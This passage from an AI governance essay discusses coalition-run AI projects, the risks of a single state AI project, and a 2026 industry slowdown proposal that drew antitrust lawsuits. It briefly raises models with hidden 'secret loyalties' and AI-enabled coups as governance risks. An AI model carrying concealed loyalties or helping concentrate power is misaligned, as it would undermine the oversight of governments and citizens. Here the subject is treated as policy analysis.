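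Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, so that the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. The agreement would expire after some years, like the first agreement behind Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Each country would have a weighted vote, fixed in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could take over by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens.

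A state-run project would give control of the best AI to people who already command an army. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single project would have no rivals able to check its systems for secret loyalties, since its own experts would know far more than anyone else. Without competitors for customers, it would also have less reason to share its best models. A hidden flaw or loyalty in those models would affect every ministry and military unit that used them. Government oversight of private companies carries a milder form of this risk, because it can make a coup by a company harder but a coup by the government easier.

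Allies can also lose their say in how a technology is used. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto two years later.

Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single AI project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If governments created one, the researchers would want legislators, courts and allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models. These protections would need to survive a crisis, which is also when a government would be most likely to start the project.

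### An agreed slowdown

An AI company may think everyone is moving too fast and still refuse to slow down alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him that day.

Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies under antitrust law, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

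Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an illegal agreement. But the plaintiffs have a serious point. In both a safety pact and a cartel, rivals agree to do less than competition would make them do, so the two can look the same from outside. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. President Trump dismissed the danger itself as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

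People outside the agreement have reason to worry about who writes the rules. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China has an interest in discrediting a plan that was partly meant to widen America's lead, but a small American company could reasonably make the same complaint.

In August, the White House met with the largest AI companies about rules for frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook was private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, Baker Botts reports. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which raises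 similar antitrust questions.

The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on what the companies agree to slow. If they delayed public releases by six months but kept training and using new models internally, they would gain an even larger advantage over everyone else. A limit on training would not have this effect if outside inspectors could check it and new companies could join on the same terms. The limit would also need a public rule for when it ends, so that the companies couldn't keep it in place just because it suited them.
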